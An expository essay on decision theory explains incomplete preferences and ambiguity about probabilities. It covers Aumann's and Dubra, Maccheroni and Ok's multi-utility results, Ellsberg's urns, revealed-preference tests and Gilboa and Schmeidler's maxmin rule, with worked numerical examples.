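# Incomplete Preferences and Ambiguity about Probabilities

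## Preferences, probabilities and the completeness axiom

Decision theory describes a person's preferences with a preference relation, which specifies which options the person considers at least as good as which others. The standard theory assumes that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists call this assumption completeness. Nielsen and Rigotti point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022) that textbooks often define rationality as completeness plus transitivity.

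Real people seem to have gaps in their preferences, for at least two reasons. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a patient choosing between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and one that offers 15 years at 90 per cent. The patient may accept every figure and still have no preference between the treatments. Economists call this incomplete preferences. Someone betting on an unfamiliar horse race clearly prefers more money to less, but doesn't know each horse's chance of winning. This is ambiguity, which means that a person's information does not fix a single probability for each event.

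The two literatures share much of their mathematics because both use a set of functions in place of a single one. But incomplete preferences and ambiguity about probabilities can occur separately. A person without precise probabilities can still rank every option, for instance by always assuming the worst, and a person with exact probabilities can leave some options unranked.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, already conceded that a person might be unable to say whether he prefers one of two alternatives or finds them equally desirable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory without the axiom. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, he called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as a standard for how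 people should choose.

### Indifferent or unranked

The basic relation is weak preference. Write A ≽ B when the person holds A to be at least as good as B. Everything else follows from whether the relation holds in one direction, in both or in neither:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.
- Unranked: neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds.

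Some theorists start from strict preference instead. They then have to distinguish indifference from incomparability, because in both cases the person strictly prefers neither option. Karni and Vierø do this by counting A as weakly preferred to B when every option the person strictly prefers to A is one they also strictly prefer to B.

People who are indifferent between two options and people with a gap in their preferences can look the same from outside, since both decline to name a favourite. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes its main example from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist prefers neither. The person would prefer a slightly better-paid legal career (A⁺) to the original one (A). If they had been indifferent between law and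 music (B), they would also have to prefer A⁺ to music, because A⁺ ≻ A and A ∼ B together give A⁺ ≻ B. But the higher pay does not seem to settle the choice, so they were not indifferent.

We therefore cannot fill the gaps by treating unranked options as ties. Music is unranked against both the original legal career and the better-paid one. If these were ties, the two legal careers would be equally good, but the better-paid one is strictly better.

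Two options can offer different kinds of good without creating a gap in an agent's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates this with two baskets of fruit, one holding 3 apples and 4 oranges and the other 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, so that adding an orange to either basket makes the shopper prefer it. Another shopper may have no ranking of the two baskets. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, so the difference between the shoppers lies in their preferences.

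### Lotteries, acts and the axioms

A lottery p is a prospect that gives each outcome x with a known probability p(x). If a utility function u assigns each outcome a number, the lottery's expected utility is Σ p(x)u(x), the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that those preferences determine u except for its zero and its unit.

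Theorists use acts for events that come without probabilities, such as horse races and tomorrow's weather. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world (rain or no rain, say) without specifying how likely each state is. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined acts with lotteries by letting the outcome in each state be a lottery. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, explain Anscombe and Aumann's metaphor, in which the horses run first and the winner determines which roulette wheel someone then spins.

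The University of Pittsburgh's lecture slides *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) describe an act that gives a person an umbrella with probability 1/2 if it rains and 1/3 if it does not. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 expects an umbrella with overall probability 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.43. Someone with a different belief about rain gets a different figure. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so an act that gives an umbrella with probability 1/2 in either weather has the same value to both people if they share the same tastes. Preferences among constant acts therefore reveal a person's tastes independently of their beliefs.

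Acts can also be mixed. In each state, the mixture αf + (1−α)h gives the lottery from act f with probability α and the lottery from act h with probability 1−α. The four main axioms are as follows, for any acts f, g and h.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two acts, at least one is weakly preferred to the other. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f |
| Transitivity | Weak preference carries along a chain. | If f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
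| Independence | Mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. | f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h, for every α strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it overturns a strict preference. | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |

The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss. On tails the person gets h whatever they chose, so their choice matters only on heads, when they get either f or g. Continuity has several versions. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) need one that also works for incomplete preferences, so in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* they require that the set of weights λ at which λf + (1−λ)g ≽ h include its endpoints, and that the set at which h ≽ λf + (1−λ)g do so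 too.

Two lesser conditions complete the list. Monotonicity: if f yields a lottery at least as good as g does in every state, then f ≽ g. Non-triviality: the person strictly prefers some act to some other. A ranking meets all six conditions exactly when there are one prior P (a probability distribution over the states) and one utility function u such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s) U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) U(g(s)),

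where the sums run over the states s and U(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f yields in state s. The preferences fix P uniquely.

Anscombe and Aumann use a roulette wheel to measure P. One bet pays the best prize if a certain horse wins, another pays it with probability p, determined by the wheel, and both pay the worst prize otherwise. The person's probability that the horse wins is the value of p at which the person is indifferent between the bets. This measurement depends on completeness, because a person with incomplete preferences may have no such value, only a range of values at which they cannot rank the bets.

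### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, challenged the single prior with a different argument. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a choice between two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100 if correct and nothing otherwise. People typically do not care which colour they bet on in a given urn. However, most of those Ellsberg asked preferred Urn II both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority preferred Urn I in both cases.

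Let p be the person's probability of red in Urn I and q the probability of red in Urn II. Then the majority's choices imply:

- Urn II for the bet on red: q > p.
- Urn II for the bet on black: 1 − q > 1 − p, so q < p.

No pair of numbers satisfies both lines. Changing the shape of the utility function doesn't remove the conflict, because all the bets have the same two prizes. Economists call the majority's pattern ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities that no single prior can explain. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and on whether it all points the same way.

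Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues, many of them leading theorists, and gave them time to reconsider, but he did not run a controlled experiment. Some, such as Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, gave answers consistent with the axioms. Others violated the axioms and stood by their choices on reflection, including Leonard Savage, who had formulated them. These responses are thin evidence of how common such violations are, but they do count against treating the violations as mere slips.

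Ellsberg held that these choices violate the complete ordering of actions, Savage's sure-thing principle (a relative of independence), or both. If the choices express strict preferences, however, giving up completeness alone cannot accommodate them. Suppose the person strictly prefers Urn II for red and strictly prefers Urn II for black. Independence and transitivity then imply, without completeness, that an even mixture of the two Urn II bets is strictly better than an even mixture of the two Urn I bets. But each mixture pays $100 with probability 1/2 whatever colour is drawn, so the person would strictly prefer a prospect to itself. Someone who wants to keep independence therefore has to say that the person does not rank the bets on the two urns against each other and merely picks Urn II.

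### The red ball

We will use a simpler example from here on. Someone is about to take a ball from an urn. Act f gives 1 unit of utility if the ball is red and 0 otherwise. Act g gives 0 if the ball is red and 1 otherwise. The outcomes are measured in utility, so attitudes to risk and money are already accounted for. The person's information about the urn is consistent with a range of priors, with the probability of red anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

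| Probability of red | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The bet on red is better than the bet against red exactly when the probability of red is above 0.5, and the person's priors lie on both sides of 0.5. Some other comparisons have the same result at every prior. A sure 0.25 is always worse than f, and a sure 0.65 is always better. A sure 0.45 is better than f at some priors and worse at others. An even mixture of f and g is worth 0.5 at every prior, because it pays 1 with probability 1/2 in either state. Gilboa and colleagues use nearly the same pair of bets for a person who knows nothing about the two states.

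### Three ways to be unsure

When a person facing such a choice says they are unsure what they prefer, they can mean that they have no ranking. The would-be lawyer or clarinettist has thought the choice through and still does not rank the two careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that could be filled in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which, from gaps that cannot be filled at all. Its example of the second kind is a person unable to say whether they prefer the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. John Broome and some other philosophers would instead describe many such cases as vagueness, where one of the usual relations holds but it is indeterminate which.

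The words can also mean that a complete ranking exists but the person has not discovered it. Only one answer would then be right, and more reflection or better observation would reveal it. This is a standard reply to Raz's example, and the small improvement does not refute it. If music ranks well above law for this person, a modest raise would not reverse the order, and a person unaware of the ranking would hesitate both before and after the raise. The test therefore rules out a tie that the person recognises, but not a ranking the person has yet to discover.

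A person may also be unable to rank two options because they don't know the relevant probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti describe someone comparing two insurance policies who is unsure how likely they are to fall ill in the coming year. This person may know which policy they would want at each probability of illness. Likewise, in the red-ball case, the person would take f if told that 55 of the 100 balls are red and g if told that 45 are. Nielsen and Rigotti contrast the person unsure about illness with a buyer who is unsure of their own tolerance for risk, and medical statistics will not help that buyer to choose.

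### Two questions

If a person has a ranking that has not yet been discovered, the situation calls for reflection or better measurement, and the standard theory can stay as it is. In the other cases, it matters whether the imprecision is in the person's tastes or their beliefs, and whether they leave options unranked or rank them anyway.

Constant acts make precise the question of whether gaps in a person's ranking come from tastes or beliefs. They yield the same lottery in every state, so if two of them are unranked, beliefs cannot be the cause. Gilboa and colleagues require a complete ranking of all constant acts, so any remaining gap must come from beliefs. Whether the ranking has gaps at all is a separate question, because a person can hold a set of utility functions or priors and still have a rule that turns the set into one order.

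| | Leaves options unranked | Ranks them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Imprecise tastes** (several utility functions) | Prefers one lottery to another only if every utility function agrees. The patient has no preference between the treatments. | Settles disagreements by a rule, such as valuing each lottery at the lowest sure sum that any of the utility functions treats as its equal. |
| **Imprecise beliefs** (several priors) | Prefers one act to another only if every prior agrees. The bets f and g are unranked. | Settles disagreements by a rule, such as valuing each act by its lowest expected utility. The bet g, worth at least 0.4, beats f, worth at least 0.3. |

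Aumann's theory without completeness is in the upper left cell, and Truman Bewley's model of Knightian uncertainty (another name for ambiguity) is in the lower left. The maxmin rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which is the cautious rule in the red-ball example, is in the lower right. A person can be in both rows at once if they are unsure of both the odds and their own tolerance for risk.

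The columns describe rankings, which behaviour does not always reveal. A person in the left column will still choose a bet if required to take one of the two, so an observer who sees someone choose g cannot tell from that choice alone whether the person ranked g above f.

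## Incomplete preferences that come from tastes

Aumann doubted completeness partly because it requires a person to be able to compare every pair of options. Some choices are so hypothetical that the person will never face them, and others are too complicated to judge by intuition. Often a person has only a rough ranking. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery that yields coffee with probability 75 per cent and tea otherwise, but prefers the lottery when the chance of coffee is 25 per cent. This person may be unwilling to name the exact probability at which they would like the lottery and the cocoa equally. They know every probability involved, so the imprecision is in their taste for the drinks.

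People break the other axioms too, but Aumann singled out completeness because he did not think a gap in someone's preferences was necessarily a mistake. The cocoa drinker's statements are all consistent, so it is hard to say what the drinker should correct. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield also argue that completeness requires preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes, and that no finite mind could form them all and keep them coherent. They do not expect this to persuade defenders of the standard theory. The argument also does little to explain why someone with only two options, such as Raz's two careers, leaves them unranked.

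### What a single utility function leaves out

Write E_p(u) for the expected utility of lottery p under the utility function u. Aumann kept the other axioms and looked for a single function u with two properties:

- If p ≻ q, then E_p(u) > E_q(u).
- If p ∼ q, then E_p(u) = E_q(u).

The implications run in one direction only. They have to, because any two numbers are comparable and some of the person's lotteries are not.

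Such a function is good for finding one defensible choice, because the person strictly prefers nothing on a menu to the lottery with the highest expected utility. But an observer who knows only u cannot recover the preferences, because when p has a higher expected utility than q, the person may strictly prefer p or may leave the two unranked. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that economists who study indecision often need to know everything the person might choose from a menu, which one function of this kind does not determine.

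In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that Theorem B in his paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger form of his continuity assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested a different approach in 1944, which they called "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They did not develop it, and Aumann wrote that he could not see how to do so.

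### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) replaced the single function with a set of functions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2004. A September 2002 draft, under the pen name Manolo (2002), contains the full proof.

The prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite set of prizes meets, as does any closed range of money such as 0 to 100. The person's weak preference ≽ over lotteries on these prizes is transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself. There are two further axioms:

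- **Independence.** If p ≽ q, then λp + (1−λ)r ≽ λq + (1−λ)r, for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If the lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, then p ≽ q.

The theorem states that a preference satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

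p ≽ q holds exactly when every function u in U gives E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u).

This is the unanimity rule applied to tastes. If one lottery has higher expected utility than another under some functions in U and lower under others, the person leaves the two unranked. If U contains a single function, the preference is complete and the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Different sets can represent the same preference. The preference stays the same if we multiply a function in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include in U the sum of two of its functions. The sum can be included because it ranks two options the same way whenever both functions do. Let ⟨U⟩ be the set of all functions obtainable from U in these ways, together with all limits of such functions. Then U and V represent the same preference exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. For a complete preference, this reduces to von Neumann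 and Morgenstern's uniqueness result.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof represents preferences geometrically. Subtracting lottery q from lottery p, prize by prize, gives a list of changes in probability that sum to zero. The set C contains p − q and all its positive multiples for every pair with p ≽ q.

Independence makes C a convex cone, meaning that C contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then independence gives ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r and ½q + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s. By transitivity, ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s. The difference between these two mixtures is half the sum of p − q and r − s, so the sum is also in C.

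With continuity, independence also holds in reverse. If the person weakly prefers one mixture to another and the two share a common part, the person has the same preference between the parts that differ. It follows that p ≽ q exactly when p − q lies in C, so the cone completely determines the preference.

Continuity also ensures that C includes its own boundary. Take two lotteries for which p ≽ q does not hold, so that p − q lies outside C. By a standard theorem of geometry, some flat surface through the origin (a hyperplane) has C on one side and p − q strictly on the other. Each such surface corresponds to a utility function v that is consistent with every comparison in C but gives p a lower expected utility than q. Let U contain all the utility functions consistent with the comparisons in C. Then the person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in U gives the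 first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

With three prizes, the lotteries form a triangle, and those weakly preferred to q fill a wedge with its point at q. Independence makes the wedge the same shape at every q. For a complete preference, the wedge is a half-plane, whose one straight edge corresponds to one utility function. A narrower wedge has two edges, each with its own utility function, and the lotteries outside both the wedge and its mirror image are unranked against q. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, builds a similar cone without lotteries, from the moves between options that a person considers favourable. With finitely many options, finitely many linear inequalities describe this cone.

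The theorem depends on its technical conditions. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it holds when the prizes form an arbitrary set and each lottery has finitely many outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, showed that a version of the theorem holds if the prizes can be listed one by one, even in an infinite list, and fails for every larger set. Similarly, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, found that a common continuity axiom is too weak when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions. The original theorem still applies to money prizes between 0 and 100 because its continuity axiom is stronger.

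### A coin flip for 100

Suppose a person has two utility functions for money: x, which is risk-neutral, and √x, which is risk-averse. The person can choose between a sure amount and a fair coin flip that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip has an expected utility of 50 under x and ½ × 10 = 5 under √x.

| Sure amount | Utility under x (flip: 50) | Utility under √x (flip: 5) | Result |
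|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 | Flip strictly preferred |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | Flip strictly preferred |
| 36 | 36 | 6 | Unranked |
| 37 | 37 | 6.08 | Unranked |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | Sure amount strictly preferred |
| 64 | 64 | 8 | Sure amount strictly preferred |

The person does not rank the flip against any sure amount strictly between 25 and 50. At 25, the two options tie under √x and the flip is better under x, so the person strictly prefers the flip. At 50, they tie under x and the sure amount is better under √x, so the person strictly prefers the sure amount.

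The example also shows how the uniqueness result works. Adding x + 10√x to the set makes no difference. Under that function, the flip is worth a sure 38.20, which is inside the existing gap. Adding x², which represents a liking for risk, raises the top of the gap from 50 to about 70.7, because x² cannot be built from the two original functions.

The rows for 25 and 50 illustrate a weakness that Evren identified in the theorem. A function in the set can give two lotteries the same expected utility even when the person strictly prefers one of them. Someone who chose by √x alone might take a sure 25 over the flip, despite strictly preferring the flip. Evren proved an alternative theorem, with a different continuity condition, in which every function in the set gives the strictly preferred lottery a higher expected utility.

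Asking people for prices can help find such gaps. The person weakly prefers the flip to any sure amount up to 25, and weakly prefers any sure amount of 50 or more to the flip. If their preferences were complete, the two amounts would be the same. *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) turns this into a general test based on what people would pay to swap one prospect for another and what they would accept to swap back. The test is difficult to use in practice because people who simply dislike giving things up also tend to ask for more than they would pay.

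### The small-improvement test

The person in the table ranks neither 36 nor 37 against the flip. Someone indifferent between 36 and the flip would prefer 37 to the flip, so this person is not indifferent. The same small-improvement test ruled out a tie between Raz's two careers.

Preferences can be incomplete even when the stakes are low. Bales and colleagues imagine someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic who learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The person would prefer the picnic at the old fare, but may still not see the increase as a reason to go bowling.

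The test can miss a gap if the improvement is too large. A sure 49.50 is unranked against the flip, but raising it to 50.50 settles the choice, as it would for someone who had been indifferent. A choice that stays unsettled after an improvement is therefore evidence of a gap, but if the improvement settles it, there could have been either a gap or a tie. A smaller improvement is less likely to miss a gap, provided the person still clearly prefers the improved option to the original.

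### Do choices reveal a complete ranking?

Many economists would object that people always end up choosing something, and that their choice shows what they prefer. Someone offered 36 or the flip, for example, will take one of them. But this objection assumes that preferences are complete, which is what it sets out to prove. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if preferences are complete, but that the inference is harder without that assumption.

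Consider a person who takes the flip over 37 and, on another occasion, takes 36 over the flip. Neither choice goes against a preference they have. If each choice revealed a ranking, however, the flip would be better than 37 and 36 better than the flip, so by transitivity 36 would be better than 37. The person prefers more money to less, so no transitive ranking fits all three facts. (A series of such swaps can also lose money, the problem known as a money pump.)

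*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a related worry about surveys that force people to choose. One interviewee had to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and the other would live 20 more years and had none. If the form allows only two answers, a choice that someone felt torn about counts the same in the data as a firm judgement.

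Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, showed how choices can distinguish a tie from a gap. Their method needs a record of every option that a person is willing to choose from each menu. The standard consistency condition for such data is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose a person is willing to choose A from a menu that also contains B. If they have been willing to choose B from some other menu containing A, the axiom requires them to be willing to choose B here too. The person in the table violates it:

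- From {36, flip} they are willing to choose either.
- From {36, 37, flip} they are willing to choose 37 or the flip, but not 36.

The person chose 36 from the first menu when the flip was also available, and the flip is choosable from the second menu. The axiom therefore requires 36 to be choosable from the second menu too, but it is not.

Eliaz and Ok weakened the axiom. An option has to be choosable from a menu only if the person has elsewhere been willing to choose it in the presence of *every* option they choose from that menu. The person has never chosen 36 when 37 was available, so they satisfy the weaker axiom. Someone indifferent between 36 and the flip would also take either from the first menu, but would choose only 37 from the second. Adding 37 therefore shows whether the person was indifferent between the original two options or had no ranking of them.

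Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, collected roughly this kind of data from 138 laboratory subjects. Each subject saw 50 menus made up from six pairs of gift cards and could select several items from each menu. Subjects who selected everything on a menu received one item at random, and those who later switched to an item they had not selected lost some cash. For 100 subjects, removing at most 15 of the 50 choices left the rest consistent with a single complete ranking. Of these 100, 83 per cent had at least one tie. However, the analysis fitted only complete rankings, and subjects might also have selected two items because they were unable to rank them, so some of the apparent ties could have been incomplete preferences.

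Another approach is to let people defer the decision. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes subjects who departed from the standard model by deferring rather than by choosing inconsistently. For most of them, the standard model explained the behaviour less well than a model with transitive but incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses when one option is best and defers otherwise.

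The objection keeps some force when an observer sees only one choice from each menu, the person cannot defer, and they always resolve gaps in their preferences in the same consistent way. Their choices will then match a complete ranking, so the observer will have no evidence of a gap. Real choices can also fit neither theory. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data in which incomplete and intransitive preferences appear together, whereas the approach of Dubra and colleagues drops completeness but keeps transitivity.

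### Not knowing one's own utility

Leonetti says that a set of utilities is usually interpreted to mean that the person is unsure about their future tastes or attitude to risk. But if the person merely doesn't know their own utility function, the standard theory lets them assign a probability to each function they might have and take the average.

Suppose the possible functions are u₁ and u₂, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The value of a lottery p is then

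π E_p(u₁) + (1−π) E_p(u₂) = E_p(ū), where ū = πu₁ + (1−π)u₂.

The equality holds because expected utility is itself an average, and the order in which one takes the two averages does not matter. The person therefore ranks lotteries by the expected value of the single function ū. This ranks every pair of lotteries, so ignorance of this kind leaves no gaps in the person's preferences. The same argument applies with more than two functions.

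However, the argument needs a common scale for the utilities. The functions √x and 10√x represent exactly the same tastes, since they differ only in their unit, but they give different averages. Suppose the person thinks x and the risk-averse function equally likely:

| Averaged utility | Value of the flip | Value of a sure 40 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x + ½√x | 27.5 | 23.2 | Flip |
| ½x + ½(10√x) | 50 | 51.6 | Sure 40 |

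The two rows have the same probabilities and differ only in the unit. The second row sets both functions to 0 at 0 and 100 at 100. This assumes that winning 100 would be worth the same to the person whichever tastes they turned out to have, and they may have no reason to believe that. Their preferences over lotteries don't determine the scale either, because by the uniqueness theorem a rescaled function represents those preferences equally well.

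The objection therefore succeeds against a person who has both a single probability distribution over their possible tastes and a common scale for comparing them. That person's ranking is complete, even if they say they are unsure. If they lack the scale, the ranking remains incomplete. It can also remain incomplete if they cannot settle on a single probability distribution, in which case they face ambiguity about their own tastes. And someone like Raz's lawyer or clarinettist may have no hidden utility function to be ignorant of.

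Averaging can still fill gaps. Dubra and colleagues proved that a suitably weighted sum of the functions in U always yields a utility function of Aumann's kind. It ranks all lotteries and keeps every strict preference and every indifference, so its ranking is a completion of the original one. Different weights give different completions, and the original preferences give no reason to choose one over another. Other methods can also fill the gaps. Cautious expected utility, for instance, values each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent, which is 25 for the flip.

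### Is independence still compelling?

All of this relies on the independence axiom, which has critics even when preferences are complete. Chambers and colleagues argue that the usual defence of the axiom is weaker without completeness, because it assumes that people can rank all possible choices, including compound lotteries constructed only for the sake of argument. McCarthy and colleagues defend the axiom as a norm for choice under uncertainty. They note that nobody would expect it to hold for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, because the ingredients affect each other's taste, whereas only one outcome of a lottery occurs.

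Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a more specific reason for doubt. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They do not rank their current holdings against a trade that gains 4 oranges and loses 2 apples, or against one that gains 4 apples and loses 2 oranges. They value any gamble in a single fruit at its average. Independence then requires them to prefer a coin flip between the two trades to keeping what they have:

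1. Take a lottery with four equally likely outcomes: gain 4 apples, lose 4 apples, gain 4 oranges, lose 4 oranges. The apple half and the orange half each average to no change, so by independence the consumer is indifferent between the whole lottery and their current holdings.
2. Add 4 oranges to the outcome "lose 4 apples" and 4 apples to the outcome "lose 4 oranges". Both changes are improvements, so the new lottery is strictly better than the current holdings.
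3. In two of the four outcomes the consumer now gains 4 oranges, and either keeps their apples or loses 4 of them. By independence these two can be replaced with a sure gain of 4 oranges and loss of 2 apples. The other two outcomes likewise become a gain of 4 apples and a loss of 2 oranges.

This leaves the coin flip between the two trades, which the consumer strictly prefers to their current holdings. But they will end up with one trade or the other, and they prefer neither to what they have now. This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if a person strictly prefers one lottery to another, they must strictly prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

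Lederman gives up independence in favor of a theory that applies it only when the person can rank all the outcomes involved against one another. The theory keeps the principle that improving an outcome improves a lottery. These principles are consistent with Negative Dominance, but under them the consumer in step 1 is indifferent between each half of the lottery and their current holdings, yet not between the whole lottery and those holdings. Lederman concedes that such failures of independence need a new justification, since the usual explanation, a concern for security, does not seem to apply. Lederman also has not found a simple utility formula for these preferences.

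Neither side has a decisive argument, but the case for independence seems somewhat stronger. Each step compares options that the consumer can rank, so the usual coin-toss argument applies directly. Negative Dominance concerns individual outcomes, so it leaves out the coin flip's average gain of one apple and one orange. The conflict does not arise in the coin flip for 100, because the person there ranks all sure amounts of money and has gaps in their preferences only where risk is involved.

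## Ambiguity with a complete ranking

People can have settled tastes and still lack precise probabilities. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who is considering extra insurance against heart disease. Five online calculators estimated his risk over the next ten years at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent.

John could pick one probability from the range and act on it. Gilboa and Marinacci object that this choice would be arbitrary, and that admitting ignorance is more rational than basing an important decision on an arbitrary number. He can instead keep the whole range and adopt a rule that still ranks every option.

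### The maxmin rule

The best-known such rule values each act by its lowest expected utility over the person's set of priors C:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s)U(f(s)).

The person weakly prefers f to g exactly when V(f) ≥ V(g). V assigns every act a number, and any two numbers are comparable, so the ranking is complete however wide the set of priors is. The values below are for the red-ball case, where the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.6.

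| Act | Expected utility if red has probability 0.3 | Expected utility if red has probability 0.6 | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (1 if red) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| g (1 if not red) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ½f + ½g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst prior for f assigns red a probability of 0.3, and the worst prior for g assigns it 0.6. The maxmin person therefore uses different priors to evaluate f and g. Under any single prior, the values of f and g would add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.3 equals the width of the range of probabilities for red.

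The rule also fits Ellsberg's two urns. Suppose the person thinks the probability of red in Urn I could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, either bet on Urn I is worth 0.3 and either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5. The person doesn't care which colour they bet on but strictly prefers Urn II for either colour, as most of the people Ellsberg asked did.

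### Why hedging breaks independence

Strict preferences of this kind conflict with independence, and the red-ball bets show where. The maxmin person prefers g to f, by 0.4 to 0.3. Now mix each bet half and half with g. Mixing g with itself changes nothing, so the result is still worth 0.4, but mixing f with g gives 0.5. The order has reversed:

- g ≻ f
- ½f + ½g ≻ ½g + ½g

Independence forbids this, because the person has mixed both bets with the same third act in the same proportion.

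The reversal happens because g hedges f but cannot hedge itself. The bet on red does badly when red is unlikely, the bet against red does badly when red is likely, and the mixture pays 1 with probability ½ whatever the colour of the ball. Gilboa and colleagues make the same point about someone who knows nothing about two states and so treats the two opposite bets as equally good. They see no reason why such a person should be embarrassed to prefer the hedged mixture to either bet alone.

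The coin-toss argument for independence is less persuasive here, because the hedge works only if the coin toss comes after the draw, as in Anscombe and Aumann's setting. If the coin comes first, the person then holds one bet, with all its ambiguity. Someone who values each bet at that point and then averages gets 0.35 instead of 0.5. A defender of independence will say that the order should not matter, since the chance of winning is ½ either way. A maxmin person who agrees, and values the coin-first gamble at 0.5 too, may want to reverse their plan once the coin has landed.

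Another difficulty is that someone who has to bet on Urn I can toss a coin to choose the colour. This gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the person seems to have no reason to pay to avoid that urn. Gilboa and Marinacci answer that most real problems lack the symmetry of the urns. A person unsure whether the globe will warm by 4 degrees within ten years has no similar way to turn that doubt into a bet with known odds.

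### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, found axioms that lead to the maxmin rule. The journal version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 is the standard reference. They keep completeness, transitivity, continuity, monotonicity and non-triviality, and replace independence with two weaker conditions:

- **Certainty independence.** f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h, for all acts f and g, every constant act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
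- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f ∼ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≽ f, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem states that a ranking meets all these conditions exactly when there are a non-constant utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set of priors C such that

f ≽ g if and only if min over P in C of Σ P(s)U(f(s)) ≥ min over P in C of Σ P(s)U(g(s)).

The preferences fix C uniquely, and they fix u except for its zero and its unit.

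A constant act has the same value under every prior, so it cannot hedge. Mixing each of f and g half and half with a sure 0.6, for example, gives values of 0.45 and 0.5, so g still ranks higher. Gilboa and Marinacci compare such a mixture to a change in the unit of measurement.

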